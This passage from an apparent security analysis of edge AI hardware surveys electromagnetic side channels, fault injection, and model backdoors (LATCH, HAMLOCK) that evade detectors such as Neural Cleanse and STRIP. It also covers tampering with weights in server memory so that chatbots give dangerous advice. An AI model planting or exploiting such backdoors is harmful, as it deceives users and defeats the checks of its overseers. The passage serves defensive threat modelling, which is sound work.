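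ModelSpy exploits an effect similar to AM radio. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves, and the strength of the waves changes as the GPU reads and writes its memory:

Received signal = steady emission × memory activity

Different types of layer use memory in different patterns, so the signal contains a rough outline of the network. ModelSpy uses its own neural network to turn this outline into a list of layers and their settings.

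Training that network required signals labelled with the layer running at each moment, which are slow to produce from radio recordings. Software can collect and label memory records automatically, so the researchers first trained the system on records from 2,300 networks. They then refined it with radio recordings from 260 other networks and tested it on 260 more that were not used in training.

The experiments used five NVIDIA desktop graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The antenna was one metre away by default. The distance and wall tests used only the 3060 Ti.

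| Test | Correct layer type | Correct layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| All five GPUs, default distance | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on one GPU generation, tested on the other | 70.5% | 67.7% |

ModelSpy's accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 42.3% at seven metres, and the researchers put its working range at six metres. They tested distance and walls separately, so the figures don't show how well it works through a wall from six metres away.

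The 97.6% is the share of moments in the signal that ModelSpy labelled correctly, so long layers count for more and missing a short layer barely changes the figure. The researchers also counted how many layers they would have to add, remove or change to correct each list. For ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, this was 20% of the number of layers. An attacker would therefore get a mostly correct list of a deep network's layers, with a fair number of mistakes.

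ModelSpy also depends on its training data. It can't easily identify unusual layers that were missing from that data. Its accuracy for layer types fell to between 67% and 83% when it was trained on networks running in one software framework and tested on another, but training on both frameworks solved this.

#### A layer structure is not the weights

ModelSpy recovers a model's layer structure but not its weights, training data or program code, so an attacker still has to find data and train the network.

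Knowing the architecture still helps an attacker design deceptive inputs. Xiao and colleagues trained substitutes for five image classifiers and used them to design altered pictures. When they didn't know the target's architecture and built the substitutes from a mixture of common ones, the pictures fooled the target 31% of the time on average. With the architectures that ModelSpy had recovered, the rate was 54%. These figures are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

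The targets were also GPUs in desktop computers, not cameras or phones. A desktop graphics card can use more than 100 watts, while the Edge TPU uses about two watts at full speed. The test networks processed 64 to 784 images at a time, which produces a longer signal than processing one picture of a face. An attacker would probably have to get much closer to a door camera. The researchers suggest that roadside computers, for example in lamp posts, might be within range. A preliminary test with a larger antenna worked from over ten metres away.

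Recovering weights from a distance is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 graphics card, behind glass, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They targeted three individual weights and assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each one. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The signal contains information about the weights, but they say exploiting it isn't yet practical.

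They recommend metal shielding against attacks from a distance. Shielding is simpler than the two defences that Xiao and colleagues suggest, radio jamming and running dummy networks alongside the real one. Jamming could disrupt Wi-Fi, and the dummy networks slow the real one. But shielding does much less against someone who has the device and can open it.

### What the threat table needs

A threat table that lists everything a device stores and who could read or change it would miss attacks that use power draw or radio emissions. During these attacks, the model file stays encrypted, the memory stays inaccessible, and the device gives correct answers. Secure boot and attestation would find nothing wrong, because the right software is running on the right hardware.

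The door camera's table does have a row for them, because the engineers considered every adverse action for every component, including observing the accelerator. But that row covers only the weights and assumes laboratory equipment at the chip. The research supports a finer division:

| What the attacker learns | Proximity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chip level | Small networks on microcontrollers; parts of networks on edge GPUs |
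| Layer settings | Chip level | 18 vision models on the Edge TPU |
| Inputs | Chip level | An attack on the Edge TPU |
| Layer settings | Nearby without contact | Five desktop GPUs |
| Weights | Nearby without contact | Three weights on one desktop GPU, with their neighbours known |

Labelling all five rows "requires physical access" would hide the difference between attacks that require holding the device and attacks that only require standing near it. CVSS doesn't help much here, because none of its attack vectors fits someone who picks up a device's radio emissions from a corridor.

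Besides being closer, an attacker who has the device can choose its inputs and run it hundreds of thousands of times. The statistical methods for recovering weights require this, and someone in the corridor usually can't do either. ModelSpy still works because layer patterns are much easier to see than individual weights, and its recordings lasted only 0.12 seconds on average. The table should therefore record whether each attack needs known or chosen inputs, and roughly how many runs it takes.

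These two situations partly overlap on the doorstep, where someone can show the camera any picture without touching it. However, they can't control the exact numbers that reach the first layer, and the household would probably notice them if they stayed long enough to show it 100,000 pictures.

Slowing the model to a third of its speed to hide its weights makes sense only after the camera's maker has closed the debug port and protected the working memory. The same is true of adding a better key store.

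## Disturbing the hardware to change or steal a model

An attacker who can hold a probe over a chip to measure it can also use one to disturb it. Fault injection exploits the errors this disturbance causes, so it doesn't require a flaw in the chip's software.

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, signals pass through the chip's transistors, and at the next tick the registers, which are small stores inside the processor, save whatever has arrived. The chip works correctly as long as the signals arrive in time:

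Signal delay + time the register needs ≤ time between ticks

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds and the slowest signal needs 8 nanoseconds. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if a brief voltage drop makes the signal take 40% longer, it needs 11.2 nanoseconds and the register saves an old or half-finished value. An early clock tick has the same effect. An electromagnetic pulse creates stray currents in one part of the chip. A laser can create them in a much smaller area, but the attacker first has to open the chip's package.

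If the wrong value is data, the processor carries on with a wrong number. If it is an instruction, the processor may carry out a different one that does nothing useful, so in effect it skips a step. Attackers can use these errors for three purposes:

| Aim | What the attacker disturbs | How often it has to work | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat a boot check | The decision to reject altered software | Once, at any start-up | Control of the device |
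| Change one answer | A calculation while the model runs | At the moment the answer matters | One wrong answer |
| Learn a secret | A calculation that uses a key or a weight | From once to many times | A key or weights, which may be the same in every device |

### Getting past the boot check

Secure boot checks the software's signature and stops if the signature is wrong. In the processor's instructions, that decision can be a single jump to an error routine. If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, it starts the altered software.

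The attacker can restart the device as often as they like, so the fault doesn't have to be reliable. If one attempt in 1,000 works and each takes two seconds, the attacker needs about 33 minutes on average. Their own software can then read the decrypted model from memory.

Developers can repeat the check so that skipping one jump isn't enough, but an attacker may be able to cause more than one fault. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi on using several glitches to defeat the glitch protections in a version of Arm's TrustZone for microcontrollers.

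The door camera's threat table omits this attack because the engineers didn't list the start-up code as a component. The attack would be serious, since altered software could open the door and expose the weights in every camera.

### Changing one answer

Faults can also make a model give a wrong answer, much as a deceptive input does. Batina and colleagues point out that a fault gives more precise control, because the attacker can introduce it at any point in the calculation.

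In a 2022 experiment that Hommes and colleagues describe, Fukuda and colleagues attacked softmax, the last step in many classifiers. Softmax turns the score *z* for each class into a probability:

Probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … ]

The softmax function turns scores of 1, 3 and 2 into probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%, so the classifier chooses the second class. To get the denominator, the processor adds up the exponentials of the scores in a loop. Fukuda and colleagues disturbed the processor's clock so that the loop ended after the first class and left the other outputs at zero. The first class then has a probability of exp(1) / exp(1), or 100%, whatever the picture shows.

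That experiment used an 8-bit microcontroller. In 2025, Bhasin and colleagues attacked a commercial accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a USB port. They fired electromagnetic pulses at it while it ran a network, and treated the network's internals as unknown. According to Hommes and colleagues, 21% of the pulses succeeded, and the researchers could repeat the resulting errors. They couldn't choose which wrong answer the stick would give.

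An uncontrolled error wouldn't help a burglar much, because a randomly damaged face template would probably match no one and the door would stay locked. The burglar would do better to disturb the comparison that follows, which is a yes-or-no decision like the boot check. The threat table lists this attack under the accelerator, but the easiest version probably targets the ordinary code that reads the accelerator's output.

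### One flipped bit in a weight

A fault can also change a weight, and the effect depends heavily on which bit it hits. For example, a quantised weight of 0.074 can be stored as the integer 37 (00100101 in binary) with a scale of 0.002. Flipping the first bit, which counts as −128, changes the weight to −0.182. Flipping the second, which counts as 64, changes it to 0.202, and flipping the last, which counts as 1, changes it to 0.072.

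Suppose also that the model is checking a stranger's face. It multiplies this weight by an input of 1, adds the result to a total of −0.100 from its other weights, and reports a match if the sum is above zero.

| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Integer | Weight | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00100101 | 37 | 0.074 | −0.026 | No match |
| Last | 00100100 | 36 | 0.072 | −0.028 | No match |
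| Second | 01100101 | 101 | 0.202 | 0.102 | Match |
| First | 10100101 | −91 | −0.182 | −0.282 | No match |

Only one of the three flips lets the stranger in. A real model adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so most single flips have no noticeable effect.

Full-precision weights are more fragile than 8-bit integers. Their 32-bit format stores a power of two in its own set of bits, and flipping the highest of these multiplies a weight of 0.074 by 2¹²⁸, to about 2.5 × 10³⁷. One weight that large can overwhelm the rest of the network. A 2026 study by Breier and colleagues, cited by Hommes and colleagues, likewise found that 8-bit integers resist a single fault better than floating-point numbers do. An earlier study, also cited by Hommes and colleagues, found that most networks had at least one weight in which a single flipped bit could cut accuracy by more than 90%.

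### Working out secrets from the errors

Fault attacks began with cryptography. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, *N* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who finds either prime can forge signatures. To save time, many devices calculate a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them. If a fault corrupts only the half for *q*, the correct and faulty signatures for the same message differ by a multiple of *p*.

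For example, let *N* be 55. If the correct signature is 18 and the faulty one is 48, they differ by 30. The largest number that divides both 30 and 55 is 5, which is one of the secret primes. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a computer can still find the common divisor directly. A single faulty signature could therefore expose the key that a device uses to prove its identity. The device can prevent this version of the attack by checking each signature before sending it.

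Attackers can recover weights with a similar idea, called a safe-error attack, if they can force a chosen bit of a weight to 1 while the chip loads it. If the model's answer changes, the bit was 0; otherwise, it was probably already 1. For example, if an 8-bit weight is 37 (00100101 in binary), forcing the second bit from the left to 1 changes the weight to 101 (01100101), while forcing the third has no effect.

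Hommes and colleagues report that Hector and colleagues used a laser to carry out a safe-error attack on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. Low bits are harder to recover this way because changing them rarely changes the model's answer. In 2026, Mun and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses instead and recovered weights from a network's output layer on an 8-bit chip. Both attacks are direct extraction, like the power measurements in Batina and colleagues' earlier work, but the attacker has to disturb the chip as well as observe it.

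### A backdoor that only a fault can trigger

Most fault attacks on neural networks cause errors that the attacker can't control. Hommes and colleagues' attack, LATCH, avoids this by preparing the model in advance to respond to a particular fault. The attacker has to tamper with the model before it reaches the device and later get close to the chip, but doesn't need access to the device's software or network.

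The attacker starts with a copy of the target hardware and looks for a fault that reliably changes one value in a known way. The researchers found several on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running 8-bit networks. In one, a pulse while a picture was being copied changed a single pixel. In others, a pulse during a convolutional layer changed one intermediate result to 127, the highest value a signed 8-bit number can hold.

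The attacker then builds a backdoor with that exact change as its trigger. The researchers did this in two ways. In the first, they overwrote one intermediate value in 10% of the training examples, labelled those examples with the target class, and trained the network as usual. In the second, which required no training data, they edited the weights of a trained network to connect that value to the target class. With either method, the network works normally until a fault produces the trigger.

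The table shows the results for two small tasks, reading handwritten digits (MNIST) and classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Task and location of the trigger | Accuracy without a fault | Electromagnetic pulses that caused the intended fault | Voltage glitches that did so | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, input pixel | 99.3% | 34.3% | 32.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 99.4% | 20.2% | 99.9% | 3 of 4 |
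| Digits, second convolutional layer | 99.4% | 17.8% | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Photographs, second convolutional layer | 84.4% | 5.8% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

Once the intended fault occurred, the network chose the attacker's class every time. The paper gives this as a 100% attack success rate, but it excludes all the pulses that did nothing, crashed the chip or caused some other error. If a proportion *p* of pulses work, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

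1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A further test targeted a multiply-and-add instruction in Arm's optimised neural-network library, and 13% of the pulses worked. If attempts are independent, that rate gives a 75% chance of success within 10 attempts. The experiment measured 76%, with a median of 6 attempts. At a 5.8% success rate, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

Networks whose weights were edited directly were somewhat less accurate than those with trained backdoors. The digit reader with edited weights was right 97.4% of the time, which Hommes and colleagues say is about the same as before the edit.

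#### Why detectors miss it

The four detectors look for backdoors in different ways. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change to a picture that forces the model to choose a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the model probably has a backdoor. This works well when the trigger is a pixel but badly when it is a value deep inside the network, because there may be no small change to a picture that produces that value.

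STRIP monitors the model while it runs instead. It blends each new picture with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. To give STRIP an advantage, the researchers had it introduce the fault during its own tests. It then found the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all harmless inputs. They think a better-balanced version is possible, but they didn't build one.

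These results come from tests on small networks, using four detectors that were not designed for this attack. A developer who inspected the weights might notice the handmade path because it relies on many weights set to zero or to an extreme value. The backdoor added through training would be harder to see.

### Why the stored model still passes its check

A signature check confirms that the model file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer's copy was safe or that the chip will run it correctly.

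| When the attacker makes the change | Check of the stored file | Later check of the copy in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer signs the model | Passes | Passes |
| In storage, after signing | Fails | Fails |
| In memory, after loading | Passes | Fails |
| In a register, while the model runs | Passes | Passes |

LATCH can combine the first and last rows. The backdoor is already in the model when the developer signs it, and the fault leaves no trace. LATCH's weight-editing version can also be applied to a finished model file, but a signature check would detect an edit made after signing.

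Attestation has the same limit. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at startup, so a fault an hour later wouldn't affect the evidence.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise verifying a model's origin before testing its behaviour, because tests can't establish which file a company has. A door camera maker that buys a face recognition model should follow this advice, but it also needs to know how the supplier trained the model. The same article describes how the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a public language model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, so hiding a backdoor can be cheap.

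### Changing weights without touching the device

Some attackers can change a running model's weights without being near the machine, as long as they can run code on it. In a Rowhammer attack, this code reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows.

Eclypsium, a security company, describes GPUHammer, an attack that got past the memory protections of NVIDIA graphics processors. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two teams have since gone further. They flipped bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards and gained full control of the host computer's memory. These attacks work only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the memory each component can reach, is off, as it is by default.

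In October 2026, Eclypsium published research on changing a chatbot's answers by altering the weights in a server's memory. The researchers made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a story from CNN. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, cites another example from Eclypsium's report, in which a small change could make a coding model favour insecure code.

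For this attack, the attacker generally needs a network connection to one of two helper computers in a data centre: the data processing unit, which handles tasks such as networking, or a small computer for managing the server remotely. The attack doesn't need physical access or use fault injection. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and write the server's memory directly. Scripps News reports that the attack takes less than a minute, which presumably doesn't include the time needed to break in. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes a way past secure boot on one of these units, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, followed by an attack on the host's memory.

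The attack also requires certain security settings to be off. NVIDIA, which worked with Eclypsium on the research, said that strong memory protections block the attack and that the scenarios were not new to the industry. Two outside experts told CNN that the findings were credible, and one described the attack as fundamentally the same as other direct memory attacks.

Few edge devices have a separate management computer, but phones and cars also contain several processors, some of which may share memory. The engineers should add a row for each component that can write to the model's memory, and check that the memory protection is on. They should list these attacks separately from electromagnetic pulses, because the attacker may be in another country and shielding the chip wouldn't help.

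### What the defences cost

The usual defence against faults is redundancy, which means doing a calculation more than once and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues tested a version that adds a random number *r* to a value and later subtracts it:

*x* = (*x* + *r*) − *r*

The chip does this twice with different random numbers. If the two results disagree, a fault has occurred. The researchers used this check to protect the copying of a picture and fired 500 single pulses. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of the attempts, and none produced an undetected error. This is good evidence that the check works, although the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

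Protecting the multiplications would slow the model much more, to roughly a tenth of its normal speed or less, because it turns one instruction into ten and needs twice as many registers. Two well-timed faults could also defeat the check. In simulation, the researchers found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to do this. Their equipment couldn't produce two strong pulses close enough together to get past the protected copying, but they name a tool that can fire them much faster.

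The door camera's maker could get some of the benefit far more cheaply by repeating only the final comparison. It could also require a match in three consecutive pictures. If each pulse has a 5.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of three in a row is

0.058³ ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

At 34.3%, the chance is still 4%, and the rule gives no real protection against the voltage glitches that worked almost every time.

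Activation checks look for implausible values inside the network or at its output. Some take very little computation. For softmax, the device can confirm that the probabilities add up to one and that the loop ran the expected number of times. It needs both checks because the early exit in Fukuda and colleagues' attack gives probabilities of 100%, 0% and 0%, which still add up to one. Neither check would catch LATCH, because softmax works correctly on the wrong scores.

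A check for unusually large intermediate values might detect LATCH. The researchers chose a large trigger value so that ordinary pictures wouldn't set off the backdoor. If the device rejected such values, the attacker would have to choose a smaller one, and ordinary pictures might then set off the backdoor during testing. But ordinary pictures sometimes produce large values too, so a strict limit would reduce accuracy.

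Glitch detectors are circuits that detect an abnormal voltage or clock signal and reset the chip. They don't slow the model down, but they take up space on the chip, and a maker can't add them to cameras it has already sold. A sensitive detector may reset the camera during a harmless power dip, while a less sensitive one may miss a pulse aimed at a small area. Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is 12.5% more memory. It corrects single flipped bits in stored weights but doesn't protect the arithmetic.

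A device also needs a safe response when it detects a fault. The door camera can keep the door locked and try again. A car reading road signs at speed can't simply stop giving answers, so an attacker who can't control the car's model might still be able to disable it.

### How practical these attacks are outside a laboratory

There is good reason to doubt that anyone will attack a model this way in the field. Hommes and colleagues used development boards and changed the software to send a signal when the target calculation began. They needed this signal to time the pulses. A finished product wouldn't provide it, so an attacker would have to recognise the right moment from the chip's power use or emissions. Hommes and colleagues say this is possible but leave it to future work.

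The paper also describes its methods as inexpensive, although the electromagnetic setup included a laboratory pulse generator and a precision stage for positioning the probe. Laser attacks require more specialised instruments. An early one needed 5 to 15 faults to work and became less effective on larger networks. Of the 17 earlier fault attacks in the paper's comparison table, 15 aimed to cause wrong answers and 2 to extract the model. Hommes and colleagues class none of them as able to force an answer the attacker chose, though two came close.

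A burglar could probably force the door in less time than it takes to open a doorstep camera, keep it running and place a probe over its processor. LATCH also requires a corrupted model, so the burglar would need an accomplice at the camera's maker or one of its suppliers.

These doubts apply mainly to changing a single answer, which the attacker has to do on the victim's device at the right moment. They matter much less for attacks on boot checks and secret keys, which a competitor can retry for a month on cameras it has bought. If every camera shares the secret the competitor wants, the attack only has to work in the laboratory.

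The single "disturb" row in the door camera's table should therefore be split into at least three rows. If the maker's model is valuable, disturbing the boot check should rank near the debug port. Disturbing the final comparison is a moderate threat to one household and easy to guard against. A backdoor triggered by a fault should rank lower for a door camera, but it deserves more attention in a device where one wrong answer is worth months of an attacker's preparation, such as a military drone.

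## Backdoors and privilege abuse that span two components

A fault-triggered backdoor such as LATCH depends on both an altered model and a disturbed chip, so engineers who examine only the model may approve it. A threat table encourages this mistake because each row covers a single component. Researchers published work in 2026 that divided a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. Others found accelerators that let an ordinary app reach memory that the operating system denies it.

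### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

An ordinary backdoored model contains the whole attack. Some neurons respond to the trigger, later layers pass the response on, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) leaves only the response to the trigger in the model and moves the rest of the attack into the chip.

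Their trigger is a square of 3 by 3 pixels. A neuron in the model's first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels *x*, plus a constant *b*:

*a* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

In the simplest version, the attacker changes one such neuron by setting its weights to zero outside the square, so that nothing else in the picture affects it. They make the trigger bright where the remaining weights are positive and dark where they are negative, then lower *b* until ordinary pictures give a negative result.

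Suppose the square has only four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The weights are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and *b* is −0.5.

| Pixels in the square | Weighted sum | Result after adding *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 (the trigger) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the trigger gives a positive result. The chip stores a number's sign in a single bit, so the circuit that detects the trigger needs to read only that bit.

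A second circuit then changes the model's output by adding a fixed amount to the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen class. The exponent sets a power of two, so adding 4 to it multiplies the score by 16. If a car's sign recogniser scores "stop" at 12 and "speed limit" at 1.5, the circuit raises the 1.5 to 24 and the car reads the sign as a speed limit.

An inspector who studied the first layer might notice the altered neuron, so the researchers also built a version with three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. These neurons separate triggered pictures from ordinary ones less cleanly, so the detection circuit compares each neuron's exponent with a threshold and acts only if all three pass. If 2% of ordinary pictures passed each threshold, independently of the other two, about 8 in a million would pass all three.

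### How well the split backdoor works and hides

The researchers tested one network on handwritten digits and two on each of the other image datasets. The ranges in the table cover these networks and the versions of the attack.

| Pictures | Loss of normal accuracy (percentage points) | Success, model alone | Success with the circuits, one neuron | Success with the circuits, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
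| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.2% | 100% | 96.8 to 97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 0.6% | 100% | 93.6 to 96% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.1% | 100% | 93 to 97% |

A developer who trained the model could notice a loss of 2.8 points, although a chip supplier might blame it on quantisation. Someone who downloaded the altered model would have no original to compare it with.

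Neural Cleanse, which was also tested on LATCH, detected none of the altered models. Neither did MNTD, which looks for statistical signs of tampering. But both also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so these results don't show that splitting the attack made it harder to detect.

The table gives scores for four other detectors of triggered pictures. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

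| Detector | What it can see | Ordinary backdoor | HAMLOCK's model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | The model's internals | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| TED | The model's internals | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| STRIP | Inputs and outputs | 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| BBCaL | Inputs and outputs | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.58 |

The main evidence that splitting a backdoor between the model and the hardware helps hide it comes from IBD-PSC and TED. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the detection tools that fail on HAMLOCK catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, but this is true only of those two. Their failure on HAMLOCK is unsurprising because the model alone classifies triggered pictures correctly, so there is no wrong answer to find. STRIP and BBCaL also did about as well as guessing when the researchers included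 the circuits and the answers were wrong.

Fine-tuning and pruning didn't remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron versions still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. In one test, the defender had examples of triggered pictures, but the model already gave the right answers for them, so there was no error for retraining to reduce by weakening the neurons that carried the signal.

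The added circuits occupy about 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, which is at most 0.1% of the area of the accelerators in the study. They increase power use by up to 3.4% on a very small accelerator and by 0.05% or less on the other two.

Amgain and colleagues call the circuits undetectable, but they didn't test any detection method. They argue that testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance and that manufacturing differences would hide the extra power use. Both arguments are plausible. However, the researchers designed the circuits with commercial software and didn't manufacture a chip.

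Other gaps separate the experiments from a working attack on a car or camera. The researchers edited the trigger into picture files, whereas a real camera would capture a printed square at an angle and in changing light. They also used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Many edge accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have a sign bit but no exponent, so an attacker would have to redesign the output circuit.

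The door camera would need a different output circuit because its model produces a face template instead of choosing a class. Bhunia, who co-wrote the paper, told Help Net Security that the detection method should also work on language models, with different changes to the output. The team is still working on that.

### Supply-chain access as physical access

HAMLOCK's attacker needs a position in the chip's supply chain, for example at the company that designs the chip or the foundry that manufactures it. The attacker also needs to alter the model, either before the victim downloads it from a public repository or when the victim hands over its own model for installation on the chip.

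As with LATCH, a signature doesn't reveal a change made before signing. If the chip's supplier alters a model that the victim has already signed, the signature no longer matches, but the signature check may run on the supplier's own chip.

This is the closest physical access possible, because the attacker can put a circuit almost anywhere on the chip. But the door camera's proximity scale covers only finished cameras, so an engineer who wrote "chip level" in the table would probably imagine a laboratory opening one camera. A dishonest chip supplier, however, could alter every camera of that type, and anyone who knew the trigger could then use the backdoor from the doorstep.

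The scale therefore needs another level, "before sale". The table should also record separately how close someone must be to use the change.

Testing finished chips may not catch a backdoor. Amgain and colleagues describe a counter that would keep the backdoor inactive until the chip had run the model a certain number of times. They also built a version that activated only when two different squares appeared in the same picture.

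*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes a malicious foundry or supplier of circuit designs. The attacker alters part of the accelerator so that it passes the final tests but wears out early and then makes errors.

This kind of attacker has to be patient and well placed. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on deployed AI accelerators. They focus on custom accelerators for edge devices and exclude ordinary processors and commercial GPUs. If an accelerator runs many different models, the attacker must also control the compiler. This software converts a model into instructions for the chip, and it has to assign the altered neurons to the altered circuits.

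### Why an accelerator can be a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program or component that misuses its own authority because someone with less authority asked it to. Nakrani describes a well-known example in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

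The same mistake can occur when an accelerator accesses memory. The operating system normally keeps apps apart by giving each one a page table, which lists the memory it may use, and the processor blocks attempts to read anything else. But to run a model, an app sends the accelerator a list of commands containing memory addresses, and the accelerator reads and writes at those addresses itself.

Danduri's earlier slides, also titled *Speed Kills*, explain the weakness using software from the chip maker NXP. All the apps share one page table on the accelerator, and the accelerator doesn't know which app sent a command. Suppose a game may use memory pages 10 to 19 and a banking app may use pages 20 to 29:

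| Request | Page table that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game reads page 25 directly | The game's own, with pages 10 to 19 | The processor refuses |
| The game tells the accelerator to copy page 25 to page 12 | The shared one, with pages 10 to 29 | The accelerator makes the copy |

The game can now read the banking app's data on page 12. It could also have the accelerator write to page 25. If the shared table includes the kernel's memory, the game may be able to take over the whole device.

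Checking every command in the kernel takes time, so designers let apps communicate with the accelerator as directly as possible through shared memory.

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examines seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. Danduri and Machiry built a tool that uses a language model to help determine how each accelerator handles memory and commands. Six of the seven allowed confused deputy attacks, in which a malicious app gets the accelerator to perform privileged operations for it.

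They estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices, though attackers may not have exploited it on any of them. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed as CVE-2025-66425. The New Indian Express credited the study to New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Machiry's doctorate is from Santa Barbara, but he works at Purdue University, according to Purdue's *Aravind Machiry*.

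The attack requires an app on the device but no physical contact. The attacker can either persuade the owner to install a malicious app or take over a legitimate one. In Danduri's demonstration, corrupting four bytes of an app's memory was enough. A phone is therefore more exposed than the door camera, which doesn't run third-party apps. An attacker who broke into one of the camera's less privileged programs could still use the accelerator to reach the face templates.

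Privilege abuse that spans two components affected phones before they had AI accelerators. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes an Android app with only ordinary permissions that used the phone's graphics chip to change the kernel.

### What the component rows miss

Written one component at a time, the two attacks look like this:

| Component | Action | Proximity | Property lost | What the row misses |
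|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model | Alter up to three neurons | Before sale | Almost none | The neurons send a signal to a circuit in the chip |
| Accelerator | Add two small circuits | Before sale | None on ordinary pictures | The model turns a trigger into something a simple circuit can detect |
| Installed app | Send commands to the accelerator | Remote | None, since apps may do this | The commands can contain another app's addresses |
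| Accelerator | Read and write memory | None of its own | None, since this is its job | It acts for apps with fewer rights than it has |

An engineer could check all four rows carefully and find little wrong. The model gives the right answers, the chip passes its tests, the app uses a permitted function, and the accelerator follows its commands.

CVSS would draw attention to the confused deputy, but only after engineers had found the flaw. If an app with ordinary privileges could use it to take complete control of the device, version 3.1 would score the flaw 7.8, assuming an unchanged scope, compared with at most 6.8 for an equally damaging physical attack.

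### Adding interfaces and suppliers to the table

The engineers can add a row for each interface, meaning each place where one component passes data or commands to another. They should record who supplied each of the two components.

| Interface | Adverse action | What the attacker needs | Property lost | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model to accelerator | Use a signal in the model to activate a hidden circuit | Access to the model and the chip before sale, then a trigger in view | Integrity | Model developer; chip vendor and foundry |
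| App to accelerator | Send an address that the app may not use | An app on the device | Confidentiality and integrity | App developer; chip vendor |
| One accelerator job to the next | Read decrypted weights left by the previous job | Control over which job runs next | Confidentiality | Two app developers; chip vendor |

The last row comes from *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on edge accelerators. An attacker interrupts a job after the accelerator has decrypted the weights, then runs another job that leaks them through its normal output.

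The supplier information helps only if it covers everyone who can change a part, including those who don't officially supply it. For the door camera, it might read:

| Part | Official supplier | Others who can change it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition model | Camera maker | Chip vendor, if it prepares the model for the chip |
| Compiler | Chip vendor | None known |
| Accelerator | Chip vendor | Foundry; suppliers of circuit designs |

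The chip vendor appears in every row, so it could carry out a split attack without an accomplice. The camera maker can reduce this risk by preparing the model in-house and checking that the weights are unchanged. But if it uses the vendor's compiler, it still has to trust that compiler.

#### The price of a larger table

The original method gives the door camera 48 combinations to consider. Its eight components also make 28 pairs:

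8 × 7 / 2 = 28

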